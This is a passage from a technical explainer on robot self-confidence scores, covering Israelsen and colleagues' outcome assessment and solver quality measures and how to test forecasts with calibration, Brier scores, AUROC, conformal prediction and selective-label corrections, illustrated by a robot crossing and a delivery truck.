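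Israelsen and colleagues therefore score the outcomes separately, after the agent has its policy, using what they call a meta-utility. They want this score to be understandable to people and, ideally, to rank policies in the same order as the agent's expected reward. The second requirement is hard to reconcile with the case against rewards. If the two rankings always agreed, the score could never show that a policy with a high average reward has an unacceptable tail, which is the situation where a supervisor most needs a separate score.

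### Weighing minutes early against minutes late

For a rollout that arrives after $t$ minutes, let the margin be $m=30-t$. It is positive for an early arrival and negative for a late one. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the mean of the positive margins, with zero entered for every rollout that misses the limit. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the mean shortfall, with zero entered for every rollout that meets it:

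$$\text{UPM}=\mathbb{E}[\max(m,0)],\qquad \text{LPM}=\mathbb{E}[\max(-m,0)].$$

At the crossing, 60 rollouts arrive 6 minutes early, 25 arrive 2 minutes early, and ten arrive 6 minutes late. Five never arrive, and the robot scores them as 60 minutes, or 30 minutes late. This gives

$$\text{UPM}=0.60\times 6+0.25\times 2=4.1,\qquad \text{LPM}=0.10\times 6+0.05\times 30=2.1.$$

The ratio $r=\text{UPM}/\text{LPM}$ is 1.95. A ratio can run from zero to infinity, which makes it awkward to report, so Israelsen and colleagues take its logarithm and pass that through a logistic curve, which squeezes any number into a fixed range:

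$$I_O=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\ln r}}-1=\frac{r-1}{r+1}=\frac{\text{UPM}-\text{LPM}}{\text{UPM}+\text{LPM}}.$$

This is the outcome assessment, which equals 1 when every rollout beats the standard, −1 when every rollout misses it, and 0 when the two moments are equal. The crossing scores $2.0/6.2=0.32$. Some papers use a scale from 0 to 1, on which the same result is $4.1/6.2=0.66$. The chance of arriving on time is still 0.85, which is a different quantity from either score.

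In the formula, UPM minus LPM is the mean margin, here 2 minutes, and UPM plus LPM is the mean distance from the limit in either direction, here 6.2 minutes. The value is therefore positive exactly when the mean arrival time is better than the standard. The spread affects only the size of the value, so a supervisor learns nothing from its sign that the mean would not show. This weakens the claim that the value recovers what an average hides.

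Like the mean, the value is therefore sensitive to how the robot scores failure. If a non-arrival counts as 120 minutes instead of 60, the LPM rises to 5.1 and the outcome assessment falls from 0.32 to −0.11, even though the robot, the ground and the 85% are unchanged. The assessment changes sign when a non-arrival counts as 100 minutes. Israelsen and colleagues mention that designers could give a captured truck an arbitrarily large delivery time, but with this formula a large enough number would push the value towards −1 for any truck with even a slight chance of capture.

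The supervisor can make the choice less arbitrary by expressing the effect of a failure in the units of the standard. If a second vehicle could deliver replacement supplies 90 minutes after the first one set off, then 90 is a defensible score for a non-arrival, and the value is 0.06. This score doesn't account for the loss of the robot, which would need a standard of its own.

The outcome assessment does have one clear advantage over the percentage, which appears when the standard changes:

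| Time limit | Chance of arriving in time | Outcome assessment (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 60% | −0.71 |
| 28 minutes | 85% | 0.00 |
| 30 minutes | 85% | 0.32 |
| 40 minutes | 95% | 0.86 |

Tightening the limit from 30 minutes to 28 does not change the percentage, because no rollout arrives between the two. But the outcome assessment falls to zero, because the 25 rollouts that take 28 minutes now have no slack, and a small extra delay would make them late.

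Israelsen and colleagues also considered a score from prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. The theory holds that losses weigh more than equal gains and that people overweight the chances of extreme results. The score would require curves that describe each user's attitudes, which are hard to obtain. Partial moments, which the researchers took from investment portfolio analysis, require only the rollouts and a threshold, but the simple version gives a minute late the same weight as a minute early. If late minutes matter twice as much to the supervisor, the LPM doubles to 4.2 and the confidence value drops from 0.32 to −0.01.

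### Different prospects with the same value

Suppose another robot arrives after 21.8 minutes in half its rollouts and after 34.2 minutes in the other half. Its margins are 8.2 minutes early and 4.2 minutes late, so its UPM is 4.1 and its LPM is 2.1. It gets the same 0.32 as the first robot, even though it has only a 50% chance of arriving in time and no risk of getting stuck.

Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a moderately positive value is ambiguous. It could come from probable small gains with a remote chance of a large loss, or from probable small losses with a remote chance of a large gain. At the extremes, the value doesn't depend on the size of the gains or losses. A robot that always arrives one second before the time limit gets a value of 1, as does one that always arrives 20 minutes early.

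One of their remedies is to change the power to which the formula raises each margin before averaging. With a power of 0, every success and every failure counts as one, so the ratio is the odds of success. (Israelsen and colleagues' name for these odds has another meaning in finance.) With a power of 2, large misses dominate.

| | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving in time | 85% | 50% |
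| Value with power 0 (odds) | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Value with power 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Value with power 2 | −0.37 | 0.58 |

The choice of power reverses the ranking. Counting successes favours the first robot, but squaring the margins favours the second because the first sometimes never arrives. Israelsen and colleagues prefer a power of 1 because it is the easiest to explain of those that reflect the size of the margins, and they recommend the odds when the only outcomes are success and failure. On the scale from 0 to 1, the odds version is the probability of success, so it is the only one of the three that a supervisor can read as a percentage.

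Another remedy is to set separate thresholds for gains and losses. If the supervisor still wants arrival within 30 minutes but can tolerate up to 36, the first robot's value rises to 0.55 and the second robot's to 1. The agent can also repeat the calculation for a range of standards, as in the table of time limits, and report all the results. At a 40-minute limit, the second robot would again get 1 and the first would get 0.86. Finally, the agent can report one value for lateness and another for the loss of the robot. This seems best for the crossing, where the two failures have little in common.

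### A version for ranked outcomes

Some outcomes have an order but no natural unit. Generalized outcome assessment handles these by sorting the possible results into ranked classes, numbered from worst to best. If $z$ is the rank of a result and $z^*$ is the lowest acceptable rank, then

$$\text{UPM}=\sum_{z\ge z^*}(z-z^*+1)P(z),\qquad \text{LPM}=\sum_{z<z^*}(z^*-z)P(z).$$

Adding 1 makes a result exactly at the standard count as a success instead of contributing nothing. With only two classes, success and failure, the ratio is again the odds.

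For the crossing, the supervisor might use four ranks: never arrives (0), late (1), on time (2), and in under 25 minutes (3). With "on time" as the standard, the UPM is $0.25\times 1+0.60\times 2=1.45$ and the LPM is $0.10\times 1+0.05\times 2=0.20$. On the scale from 0 to 1, the value is $1.45/1.65=0.88$. Ranks remove the need to assign a number of minutes to "never", but the value now depends on an arbitrary number of classes. If the supervisor splits "late" into up to 10 minutes late, 10 to 20, and over 20, all the late rollouts land in the mildest class. The forecast is the same, but a non-arrival is now four ranks below the standard instead of two, and the value falls to 0.83.

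The formula that converts the ratio to a confidence value appears to contain a misprint in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*. The paper gives

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-r}},$$

where $r$ is the ratio of the two moments. Neither moment can be negative, so $r$ is at least 0 and the formula can never give less than 0.5. Yet the paper assigns verbal labels to values below 0.25, and reports confidence of essentially zero once the robot knows that a wall blocks its path. It also describes the ratio as running from negative to positive infinity, which is true of the ratio's logarithm. A logarithm therefore seems to be missing. Putting it back gives

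$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ln r}}=\frac{\text{UPM}}{\text{UPM}+\text{LPM}},$$

which covers the full range from 0 to 1 and matches the form in Israelsen and colleagues. The difference is large enough to matter to anyone who copies the printed version. For a ratio of 1.95 it gives 0.88 instead of 0.66, and for a completely blocked path it gives 0.5 instead of 0.

The same experiments used ten rollouts for each confidence value. A margin-based value is unstable with so few, because one very bad outcome can outweigh all the others. Suppose ten rollouts of the crossing contain six arrivals at 24 minutes, three at 28 and one at 36. The outcome assessment, on the scale from −1 to 1, is 0.75. If one of the 28-minute arrivals were instead a non-arrival, scored as 60 minutes, the assessment would fall to 0.05, while the share of rollouts that arrive in time would fall only from 90% to 80%.

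An agent can also use its confidence values without reporting them. Conlon and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to deliver cargo to any one of three goals on a grid with craters and patches of dust. It assessed all three and drove to the one with the highest value. When the obstacles did not move, it completed significantly more of its 100 deliveries than a vehicle that picked goals at random. A value such as 0.66 is not a probability, but that does not matter here as long as the agent scores every option in the same way. The test favoured the method, however, because the world model was a copy of the simulated environment, including the position of every obstacle.

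### When the best policy still earns low confidence

The delivery truck example shows how an outcome assessment can separate a hard task from a poor plan. Israelsen and colleagues gave the truck an exactly calculated optimal policy and used the truck's total reward as the outcome, with zero as the standard. Given the reward values, the truck must arrive within ten steps without being caught to meet this standard.

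In 10,000 simulated runs on one road map, the rewards formed two clusters, one for arrivals and one for captures. The gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, and the outcome assessment was negative. No better policy existed, so the negative assessment was due to the roads and the starting positions. A dispatcher would do better to change the route network or the departure point than to order new planning software.

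The researchers then ran the truck 1,000 times on each of three progressively easier maps, using the same planning method and reward. On the hardest map, the gang could always cut the truck off, and the confidence value indicated no chance of success. On the next map, the truck had some chance of escape, but confidence stayed low because few roads led to the destination. The easiest map had several escape routes, and confidence rose substantially.

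The example also shows the weakness of using reward as the outcome. A truck that evades the gang for 20 steps and then delivers its doughnuts scores −1,000, the same as one the gang catches at once. Israelsen and colleagues accept that the value here measures how quickly the truck arrives and is a poor measure of how well it evades capture.

In a further test on the easiest map, the researchers gave the truck a policy from a planner that had stopped before finding a good solution. Every simulated reward was negative, so the outcome assessment was −1. That forecast was correct for this truck, but the −1 on the hardest map had a completely different cause. The dispatcher needs a second number to know whether to replace the planner or cancel the delivery.

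### Solver quality

The outcome assessment is one of five factors in Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. The others are solver quality, which rates the planning method; model validity, which rates the world model; alignment with user intent; and past experience. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) uses an athlete to explain the difference between solver quality and outcome assessment. A very able athlete may be too far behind to win, which corresponds to high solver quality and a low outcome assessment. A poor athlete may be too naive to judge the game, and similarly, an outcome assessment from a poor planner deserves little trust.

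The researchers rate a planner by comparing it with a reference planner that has more time, memory or processing power than the agent will have in the field. The optimal policy would be the ideal reference, but an agent that could compute it would not need an approximate planner. The comparison uses the rewards that the two planners earn in simulation, because this works even when the planners represent the task in different ways. Comparing how many situations each policy covers would be misleading, since a bad policy can cover all of them.

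Running the reference planner on every new task would defeat its purpose. The researchers therefore run it in advance on training tasks and train a surrogate, a model that predicts the reference planner's mean reward and standard deviation from features of the task. In the field, the agent simulates only its own planner and compares the result with the surrogate's prediction. The researchers borrowed the idea from work on predicting how long an algorithm will take on a given problem.

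The comparison uses the Hellinger distance, $H$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If the agent's planner has mean reward $\mu_C$ and standard deviation $\sigma_C$, and the reference has $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$, then for two bell curves

$$H^2=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_C\sigma_T}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_C-\mu_T)^2}{4(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2)}\right).$$

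The distance does not show which planner is better, and it can be close to 1 for a difference too small to matter. Two planners that always take 24 and 25 minutes do not overlap at all. The researchers therefore attach a sign and scale the distance by the difference in means relative to the range of rewards, from $r_L$ to $r_H$, seen in training:

$$M=\operatorname{sgn}(\mu_C-\mu_T)\sqrt{\frac{|\mu_C-\mu_T|}{r_H-r_L}}\;H,\qquad I_S=\frac{2}{1+e^{-5M}}.$$

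A solver quality $I_S$ of 1 means the agent's planner matches the reference. Values near 0 mean it is much worse, and values near 2 mean it is much better.

The formulas above differ from the printed ones in two places. First, the 2025 paper subtracts the agent's mean from the reference's, which would give better planners lower scores and contradicts the paper's own examples. The order used here is from the 2018 paper. Second, both papers divide $M$ by 5, whereas the formula above multiplies it by 5. Multiplication matches the scale both papers describe, in which $I_S$ nearly reaches its limits when $M$ is 1 or −1. Division would keep $I_S$ between 0.90 and 1.10 for any difference within the observed range of rewards.

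Suppose the robot's planner crosses the rough ground in 24 minutes on average and the reference planner in 21, both with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, excluding runs that get stuck. If arrival times in the training tasks spanned 60 minutes, the solver quality is 0.81. If they spanned only 15 minutes, the same 3-minute gap is larger relative to the range, and the solver quality drops to 0.63. Like the outcome assessment, solver quality depends partly on a choice unrelated to the present task, in this case which tasks the designers used for training.

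Israelsen and colleagues tested the measure on the delivery truck, using planners that simulate many possible sequences of moves and differ in depth, the number of moves they look ahead. On a small map with 13 intersections and a reference depth of 9, planners with depths of 6 to 10 scored about the same as the reference, and those with depths of 1 to 3 scored much worse. On a map with 45 intersections and a reference depth of 25, only depths of 22 and 28 came close. Planners with depths of 7 and 10 did very badly there, and a dispatcher who had only seen the truck succeed with similar depths on the small map would have had no warning.

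On the larger map, the planner that looked one move ahead scored 0.83, better than those with depths of 4 to 19. The researchers suggest that the intermediate planners searched far enough ahead to detect danger but not far enough to find a way around it, so they lost points by loitering. This is a reason to measure quality from results, since ranking these planners by depth would have put them in the wrong order.

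Those two tests simulated the reference planner directly. In later tests on the small map, the researchers used the surrogate and varied how often the truck went in the direction it chose. A planner with a depth of 3 scored slightly above the reference, which had a depth of 8, when the truck went the chosen way a quarter of the time, and slightly below it when the truck did so three quarters of the time. This pattern is plausible because looking further ahead helps less when the truck seldom goes where the planner sends it.

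The simple surrogate learned from 341 random road maps and used two features, the number of intersections and the reliability of the truck's movements. It left out the truck's and the gang's distances from the destination, which the researchers accept are probably relevant. Describing each reward distribution by a mean and a standard deviation also obscures the two clusters, arrival and capture, that make the delivery risky. In 2018, Israelsen and colleagues recommended that the surrogate report its own uncertainty, so the agent could tell when a new task was too unlike the training tasks for the comparison to mean much.

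The researchers also simulated one delivery on each of the 341 maps. Trucks succeeded more often when solver quality and the outcome assessment were both high, though a few with low values on both succeeded by luck. This supports reporting the two together. A bad planner undermines the outcome assessment, but a hard task does not undermine solver quality. Both also rely on the world model, which needs to be checked separately against what the agent observes.

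### What is missing for user intent and past experience

Alignment with user intent concerns whether the agent is solving the problem the user meant. Israelsen and colleagues divide it into correctness, which is whether the agent's rewards reflect the user's preferences, and coverage, which is whether the agent's description of the task includes everything relevant. Existing methods that infer preferences from a person's behaviour could help measure correctness. Coverage fails if, for example, the supplies at the crossing must stay dry but the robot's model has no variable for water. The robot can then report high confidence in a delivery that ruins them.

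The researchers know of no method that computes coverage, but they set out conditions that one should meet. Adding a relevant variable should raise the score, removing one should lower it, and equivalent descriptions of a task should score equally. The last condition is difficult because any task has infinitely many equivalent descriptions. The researchers speculate that language models could question users about their goals, and that other learned models could test whether a task description is rich enough to express those goals.

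The past-experience factor should include real attempts at the same task and at related tasks, including attempts by other agents. If high fuel prices led the motorcycle gang to abandon long chases and wait in ambush where escape is difficult, the truck's model would contain nothing about the change, but another delivery company's records might. Frasca and colleagues demonstrated a humanoid robot that updates a stored success rate after each action, which covers a small part of this factor. There is still no general formula, including a rule for how similar an earlier task must be to count and how much weight it should get against the simulations.

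There is also no settled way to combine the five factors. Israelsen and colleagues suggest listing them side by side or reporting the worst. Reporting the worst is attractive for safety, since one serious shortfall can ruin a task, but the factors' present scales are not directly comparable. For example, an outcome assessment of 1 is the highest possible, while a solver quality of 1 means only that the planner is as good as its reference, which may itself be poor.

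## Testing whether the forecasts can be trusted

A buyer deciding whether to accept the robot's self-assessment software might compare its forecasts with the results of real missions. The arithmetic is fairly easy, and most of the serious mistakes come from choosing the wrong missions to compare.

### Fix the rules before the first mission

The tester first writes down what counts as success, and the software logs every forecast before the robot sets out, so nobody can adjust either afterwards. In the simulations by Zuo and colleagues, for example, an attempt succeeded only if the robot reached its goal within a set time without rolling over or falling.

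Tests also need a rule for when a human may intervene. In *TravSUITE* (2026), a full-size off-road vehicle drove a 1.4-kilometre course in snow, and the safety operator could intervene only if a collision seemed imminent or the vehicle stopped making progress. Without such a rule, a nervous operator would intervene more often than a relaxed one, and the same forecasts would look better or worse depending on the operator.

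Forecasts should be tested against the outcome of the whole mission. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) argues that well-calibrated confidence in individual actions is not enough to predict whether a run will succeed. For example, a robot can be rightly confident in each movement and still arrive late.

### Check calibration and discrimination together

If 85% of missions succeed, a program that always forecasts 85% is calibrated but useless for choosing between missions, with a Brier score of $0.85\times0.15=0.1275$ and an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose three quarters of the missions are on dry ground, where 95% succeed, and the rest are on wet ground, where 55% succeed. A program that forecasts these two rates still averages 85%, but it has a lower Brier score of 0.0975 and a higher AUROC of about 0.79.

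To see where the improvement comes from, group the missions by forecast. If group $k$ has forecast $p_k$, observed success rate $o_k$ and share $w_k$ of the missions, and the overall success rate is $\bar o$, then

$$\text{Brier score}=\bar o(1-\bar o)-\sum_k w_k(o_k-\bar o)^2+\sum_k w_k(p_k-o_k)^2.$$

The first term is the score of the constant forecast. The subtracted term rewards the program for separating good missions from bad ones, and here it equals $0.75\times0.10^2+0.25\times0.30^2=0.03$. The last term penalises miscalibration and is zero for both programs.

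An overconfident program might forecast a 99% chance of success on dry ground and 85% on wet. Its AUROC would still be 0.79, and its Brier score of 0.1212 would be better than the constant forecast's. But a supervisor who approves every mission with a forecast above 80% would send the robot onto wet ground, where it fails 45% of the time. A program should therefore be required, at a minimum, to beat the constant forecast and to keep its calibration error below a separate limit.

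*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecast that was calibrated but useless. The paper estimates how likely a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, is to succeed. During simulated tasks, always forecasting the average success rate gave the lowest calibration error of the methods compared, 0.017, but an AUROC of 0.5. The paper's own method had a calibration error of 0.062 but an AUROC of 0.876, and it improved the Brier score from 0.094 to 0.068.

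Their 151 runs on a physical arm are less convincing. The Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker, and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always forecasting each task's own success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. The method did beat forecasting a single average across all three tasks, so it could tell easy tasks from hard ones, but these scores don't show that it could tell a good attempt at folding a towel from a bad one. Comparing it with each task's success rate is slightly unfair, because nobody knows the exact rates in advance. Still, a tester should make this comparison for every type of mission, since a supervisor may already know that wet crossings are harder.

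### Read the reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows where the forecasts go wrong. The tester sorts the missions into bins by forecast, then plots one point per bin, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of missions that succeeded on the vertical axis. A bin's forecasts are calibrated if its point falls on the diagonal, overconfident if it falls below, and too cautious if it falls above.

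The constant forecast gives a single point on the diagonal, at 85%. The better program gives two points on the diagonal, at 55% and 95%. The overconfident program's two points are both below the diagonal, slightly at 99% and by 30 percentage points at 85%. The horizontal spread of the points therefore matters as well as their distance from the diagonal.

Expected calibration error averages the vertical distances, weighting each bin by its number of missions. For the overconfident program it is $0.75\times0.04+0.25\times0.30=0.105$. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) reports it alongside the Brier score and the log loss, which is $-\log p$ for a success and $-\log(1-p)$ for a failure. A failure after a 99% forecast gives a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6, compared with 0.64 and 1.6 after an 80% forecast, so the log loss suits a buyer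 who particularly fears confident mistakes. Both scores are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability, so a vendor gains nothing by misstating it.

Small bins can be misleading. If a perfectly calibrated robot forecasts an 80% chance of success for each of 20 missions, the observed success rate will differ from 80% by about 7 percentage points on average. The diagram should therefore show the number of missions and an error bar for each point.

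Robots often give high forecasts, so a random sample may contain very few between 40% and 70%, where many of the hard decisions lie. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of police crash reports, solves a similar problem by choosing test cases according to the model's forecast probability, to get enough in the middle range. A tester can choose missions the same way, then reweight the results to match the normal mix of missions when calculating overall scores.

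### Score the arrival times

When the robot forecasts a range of arrival times, the basic check is interval coverage, the share of actual times that fall inside the range. Of the 100 rollouts of the crossing, 60 take 24 minutes, 25 take 28, 10 take 36 and 5 never arrive, so the interval from 24 to 36 minutes should contain 95% of real missions. The tester must also record the interval's width, because a uselessly wide interval, such as one minute to ten hours, would have even higher coverage.

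Quantile loss scores a single point in the distribution. If $q$ is the forecast of the time by which a share $\tau$ of missions should arrive, and $y$ is the actual time, the loss is

$$L_\tau=\begin{cases}\tau(y-q), & y\ge q\\(1-\tau)(q-y), & y<q.\end{cases}$$

In 90% of the rollouts, the agent arrives within 36 minutes, so 36 minutes is the forecast. Arriving after 28 minutes is 8 minutes early and gets a penalty of $0.1\times8=0.8$, while arriving after 41 minutes is 5 minutes late and gets $0.9\times5=4.5$. Each late minute is penalized more than each early one because only a tenth of missions should take longer than the forecast.

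To score the whole distribution, the tester can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_0^{T}\big(F(t)-\mathbf 1[y\le t]\big)^2\,dt.$$

Here $F(t)$ is the forecast chance of arriving by time $t$, and the bracket equals 1 once the robot has arrived and 0 before. The integral adds up the Brier scores for every possible time limit up to a cut-off $T$. The result is in minutes, and lower is better. With a cut-off of 60 minutes, the crossing forecast scores 0.9 if the robot arrives after 24 minutes, 1.7 after 28, 7.3 after 36, and 28.9 if it never arrives.

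The cut-off $T$ gives non-arrivals a finite score without assigning them a made-up arrival time. A later cut-off makes non-arrivals count for more, but the score remains proper, so an honest forecast still gets the best expected score. The tester should choose $T$ in advance and use the same value for every system being compared.

Runs in which the robot never arrives need to stay in the data, because dropping them would make a robot that fails to arrive on one run in 20 look as good as one that always arrives. When testers measure how often the actual time falls within the forecast interval, a non-arrival counts as a miss for any interval with a finite upper end. If the supervisor stops a run after 20 minutes for an unrelated reason, the tester knows only that the crossing would have taken more than 20 minutes. Methods for censored data can use this partial information, but they give misleading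 results if supervisors tend to stop runs that are going badly.

### Run enough missions

Suppose the vendor claims an 85% success rate and the true rate is 75%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tester needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.85\times0.15}+0.84\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}}{0.10}\right)^2\approx113,$$

or about 110 missions. Comparing two robots takes many more, because both success rates are uncertain. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, puts the number at about 356 per robot to distinguish 60% from 70%. It also calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 83.2%, so even a perfect run of 20 does not establish the vendor's 85%.

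The 110 missions test only the average. Telling a 55% forecast for wet ground apart from a true rate of 45% takes about 190 missions on wet ground. Only one mission in four is on wet ground, so a tester who waits for them to occur naturally will need nearly 800 missions in total.

Discrimination is also hard to measure when failures are rare. In 110 missions with an 85% success rate, only 16 or 17 fail, and the better program's AUROC of 0.79 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.91. That interval excludes 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing, but it is too wide for most comparisons between vendors.

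These figures assume independent missions. *Physical AI* warns that shared set-ups, operators or continuous operation can make robot trials correlated, and crossings on the same day go through the same mud. If the robot makes ten crossings a day and results within a day have a correlation of 0.2, each mission provides $1/(1+9\times0.2)$, or about 36%, as much information as an independent one. The 110 missions then provide about as much information as 40 independent ones. Spreading the same 110 missions over more days would reduce this loss, but testing would take longer.

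Finer scores can reduce the number of trials needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, cites a difference between robots that takes 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 with a continuous score. Arrival time is continuous, so recording only whether the robot met the 30-minute limit discards useful information. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines continuous scores with sequential tests, which let the tester stop early while controlling the error rate. A tester who instead runs an ordinary test after every mission and stops at the first significant result will reject too many systems whose forecasts can be trusted.

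### Repeat the test when conditions change

Passing the test in summer says little about November. If forecasts become consistently too high or too low, the simplest remedy is recalibration. Platt scaling replaces each confidence value $c$ with

$$g(c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from a set of missions with known results. These two numbers are enough to turn the overconfident program's 99% and 85% into 95% and 55%. But as long as $a$ is positive, the formula keeps missions in the same order, so it leaves AUROC unchanged and cannot rescue a program that always forecasts 85%.

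Recalibrating forecasts for new conditions also requires results from those conditions. Huang and colleagues recalibrated their method on completed runs from each of two sets of altered simulated tasks, then reported Brier scores of 0.045 and 0.033, compared with 0.165 and 0.175 for an earlier method. These results show that the method can adapt, but a supervisor can't use them to judge how far to trust its first forecast after conditions change, such as after a storm.

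Conformal prediction uses past errors to put a guaranteed margin around a forecast:

1. With the forecasting software fixed, the robot completes $n$ calibration missions.
2. The tester records how many minutes later than forecast the robot arrived on each one, with a negative number for an early arrival.
3. The tester sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the tolerable miss rate.
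4. The robot adds that number to its next forecast.

With 99 missions and a miss rate of 10%, the position is 90. If the 90th number is 5 minutes, the robot turns a forecast of 24 minutes into a promise to arrive within 29. When the new mission resembles the old ones, its delay is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A robot that never arrives counts as infinitely late, so if this happens in ten of the 99 missions, the 90th number is infinite and the robot can't promise any arrival time.

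The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the observations are reordered. It assumes nothing about the terrain or the quality of the world model. The paper notes that updating the agents' control policies can break the guarantee, so a software update should trigger a new test. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds that worn hardware, drifting sensors, different operators, and correlation between successive measurements can also break it.

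Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to average coverage across all missions. If a quarter of missions are on wet ground, coverage of 98% on dry ground and 66% on wet ground averages 90%. If a rainy season raises the wet share to three quarters, the average falls to 74%, even though coverage on each kind of ground is unchanged. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) reports that the standard method missed its target in some mixtures of conditions. Calibrating wet and dry missions separately would solve this particular problem if there are enough of each.

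*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a bound on how much coverage a general change can cost. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of errors, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A miss rate of $\alpha$ can then rise to

$$\alpha+\frac{n}{n+1}(2d-d^2).$$

For the 99 missions and a distance $d$ of 0.2, guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to about 54%. The tester can't know $d$ without data from the new conditions, so the formula is more useful for warning about the drop in coverage than for correcting it.

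Losses can be worse in practice. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained networks on simulated images to estimate a spacecraft's position and orientation, then calibrated their intervals to 90% coverage on other simulated images. For the networks that adapted best to the task, the orientation intervals covered 89% to 91% of new simulated cases. On real images of a physical spacecraft model, they covered 21% to 38% in diffuse light and 9% to 15% in harsh, direct light. For one version of the network, restoring 90% coverage in harsh light would have required an interval containing about 78% of all possible orientations, which is useless for navigation.

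Dolgov also explains why two extensions of conformal prediction don't fit this case. One reweights the old data to resemble the new, which requires the two to overlap. The other adjusts the interval after each error, but a spacecraft in orbit receives no correct answers. The second extension suits a ground robot better, because the robot's arrival time is known after every crossing.

A tester can prepare for some changes by including them in the calibration missions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects or reworded instructions to the data used to train and calibrate a failure detector. The detector's score for separating failures from successes on a physical arm rose from 0.55 to 0.67 with one policy and from 0.26 to 0.38 with another. A detector that always predicts failure scores 0 on this scale, so these are not ordinary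 AUROC values. The gains are useful, but the detector remained weak with the second policy.

### Keep the simulator out of the final test

Checking the 85% forecast against more rollouts from the same world model can catch programming errors or too few rollouts, but it cannot detect errors in the model, because the new rollouts share them. A stricter test uses a separate simulator as the "real" world, as Acharya and colleagues did for their Brier scores, but it still misses anything that both the simulator and the world model leave out.

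In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) built a detailed simulation of a low-cost robot arm and ran five control policies in the simulation and on the physical arm. The simulation ranked all five in the correct order but, like some of the video world models, overestimated their success rates, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

Subtracting a standard correction from simulated success rates would not be safe, because simulations can underestimate success. In *DREAM* (2026), a simulation reconstructed from a real scene also ranked policies correctly, but its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low.

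Learned world models can also fail at discrimination, meaning telling successes from failures. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot movements and ran them to see which failed. On one set of tabletop tasks, a released world model gave success-like values to 79% of the failures, and its AUROC was 0.497, about the same as chance. Further training on the altered runs cut that share to 30% and raised the AUROC to 0.743, but the share of successes misclassified as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

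On another set of tasks, the same released model would have passed a test that checked only for overconfidence, because it rated just 2.5% of failures as successes. But it also rated 99.7% of successes as failures, and its AUROC was still near 0.5.

The final test needs missions that played no part in building, tuning or calibrating the system. Even real missions aren't independent evidence if they were used to build or tune the world model.

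### Run some of the missions that the supervisor would cancel

A supervisor who trusts the forecasts will cancel missions with low forecasts, so those missions produce no results. If the supervisor cancels every mission with a forecast below 70%, all the wet crossings disappear from the record, leaving only dry ones with a forecast of 95% and a success rate of 95%. The record would look the same if the true success rate on wet ground were 90%, and the supervisor would be cancelling good missions needlessly. AUROC also falls to 0.5, because all the remaining forecasts are identical.

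Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes the same setup, in which the outcome is visible only when the model's own score passes a threshold. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) relates the problem to verification bias in medicine, where researchers can misjudge a diagnostic test if only selected patients also get a definitive test.

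If a quarter of missions are cancelled and 71% run and succeed, the success rate had every mission run could be anywhere from 71%, if the cancelled missions would all have failed, to 96%, if they all would have succeeded. Running more missions of the same kind does not narrow this range. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates similar ranges for the risk of extreme losses and identifies where collecting more outcomes would narrow them most.

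The cleanest solution is to run every mission in the acceptance test and hide the forecasts from the supervisor until it ends. If that is too dangerous or expensive, the tester can randomly choose one in five of the low-confidence missions, send the robot with a dummy load, and count each result five times. The choice has to be random because if the supervisor picks the wet crossings that look easiest, their results will make the 55% forecast seem too pessimistic.

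### Test the supervisor's understanding separately

The metrics collected by Norton and colleagues include some for the robot's assessment and others for the human's understanding of it. These are the most relevant to an acceptance test:

| Applies to | Metric | Measurement at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's assessment | Alignment of uncertainty and performance | Correlation between the spread of a forecast and the result |
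| Robot's assessment | Predicted vs. actual completion time | Error in the forecast arrival time |
| Robot's assessment | Accuracy vs. rejection curve | Success rate on accepted missions as the robot declines more of them |
| Robot's assessment | Risk-averse reward | Total points for successes, failures and refusals |
| Robot's assessment | Forecasting time | Minutes between a warning and the failure |
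| Human's understanding | Perception clarity | Accuracy when the supervisor repeats the report |
| Human's understanding | Comprehension clarity | Number of questions about what the report means |
| Human's understanding | Expectations | Accuracy of the supervisor's own prediction |
| Human's understanding | Projection clarity | Ease of making a prediction from the report |
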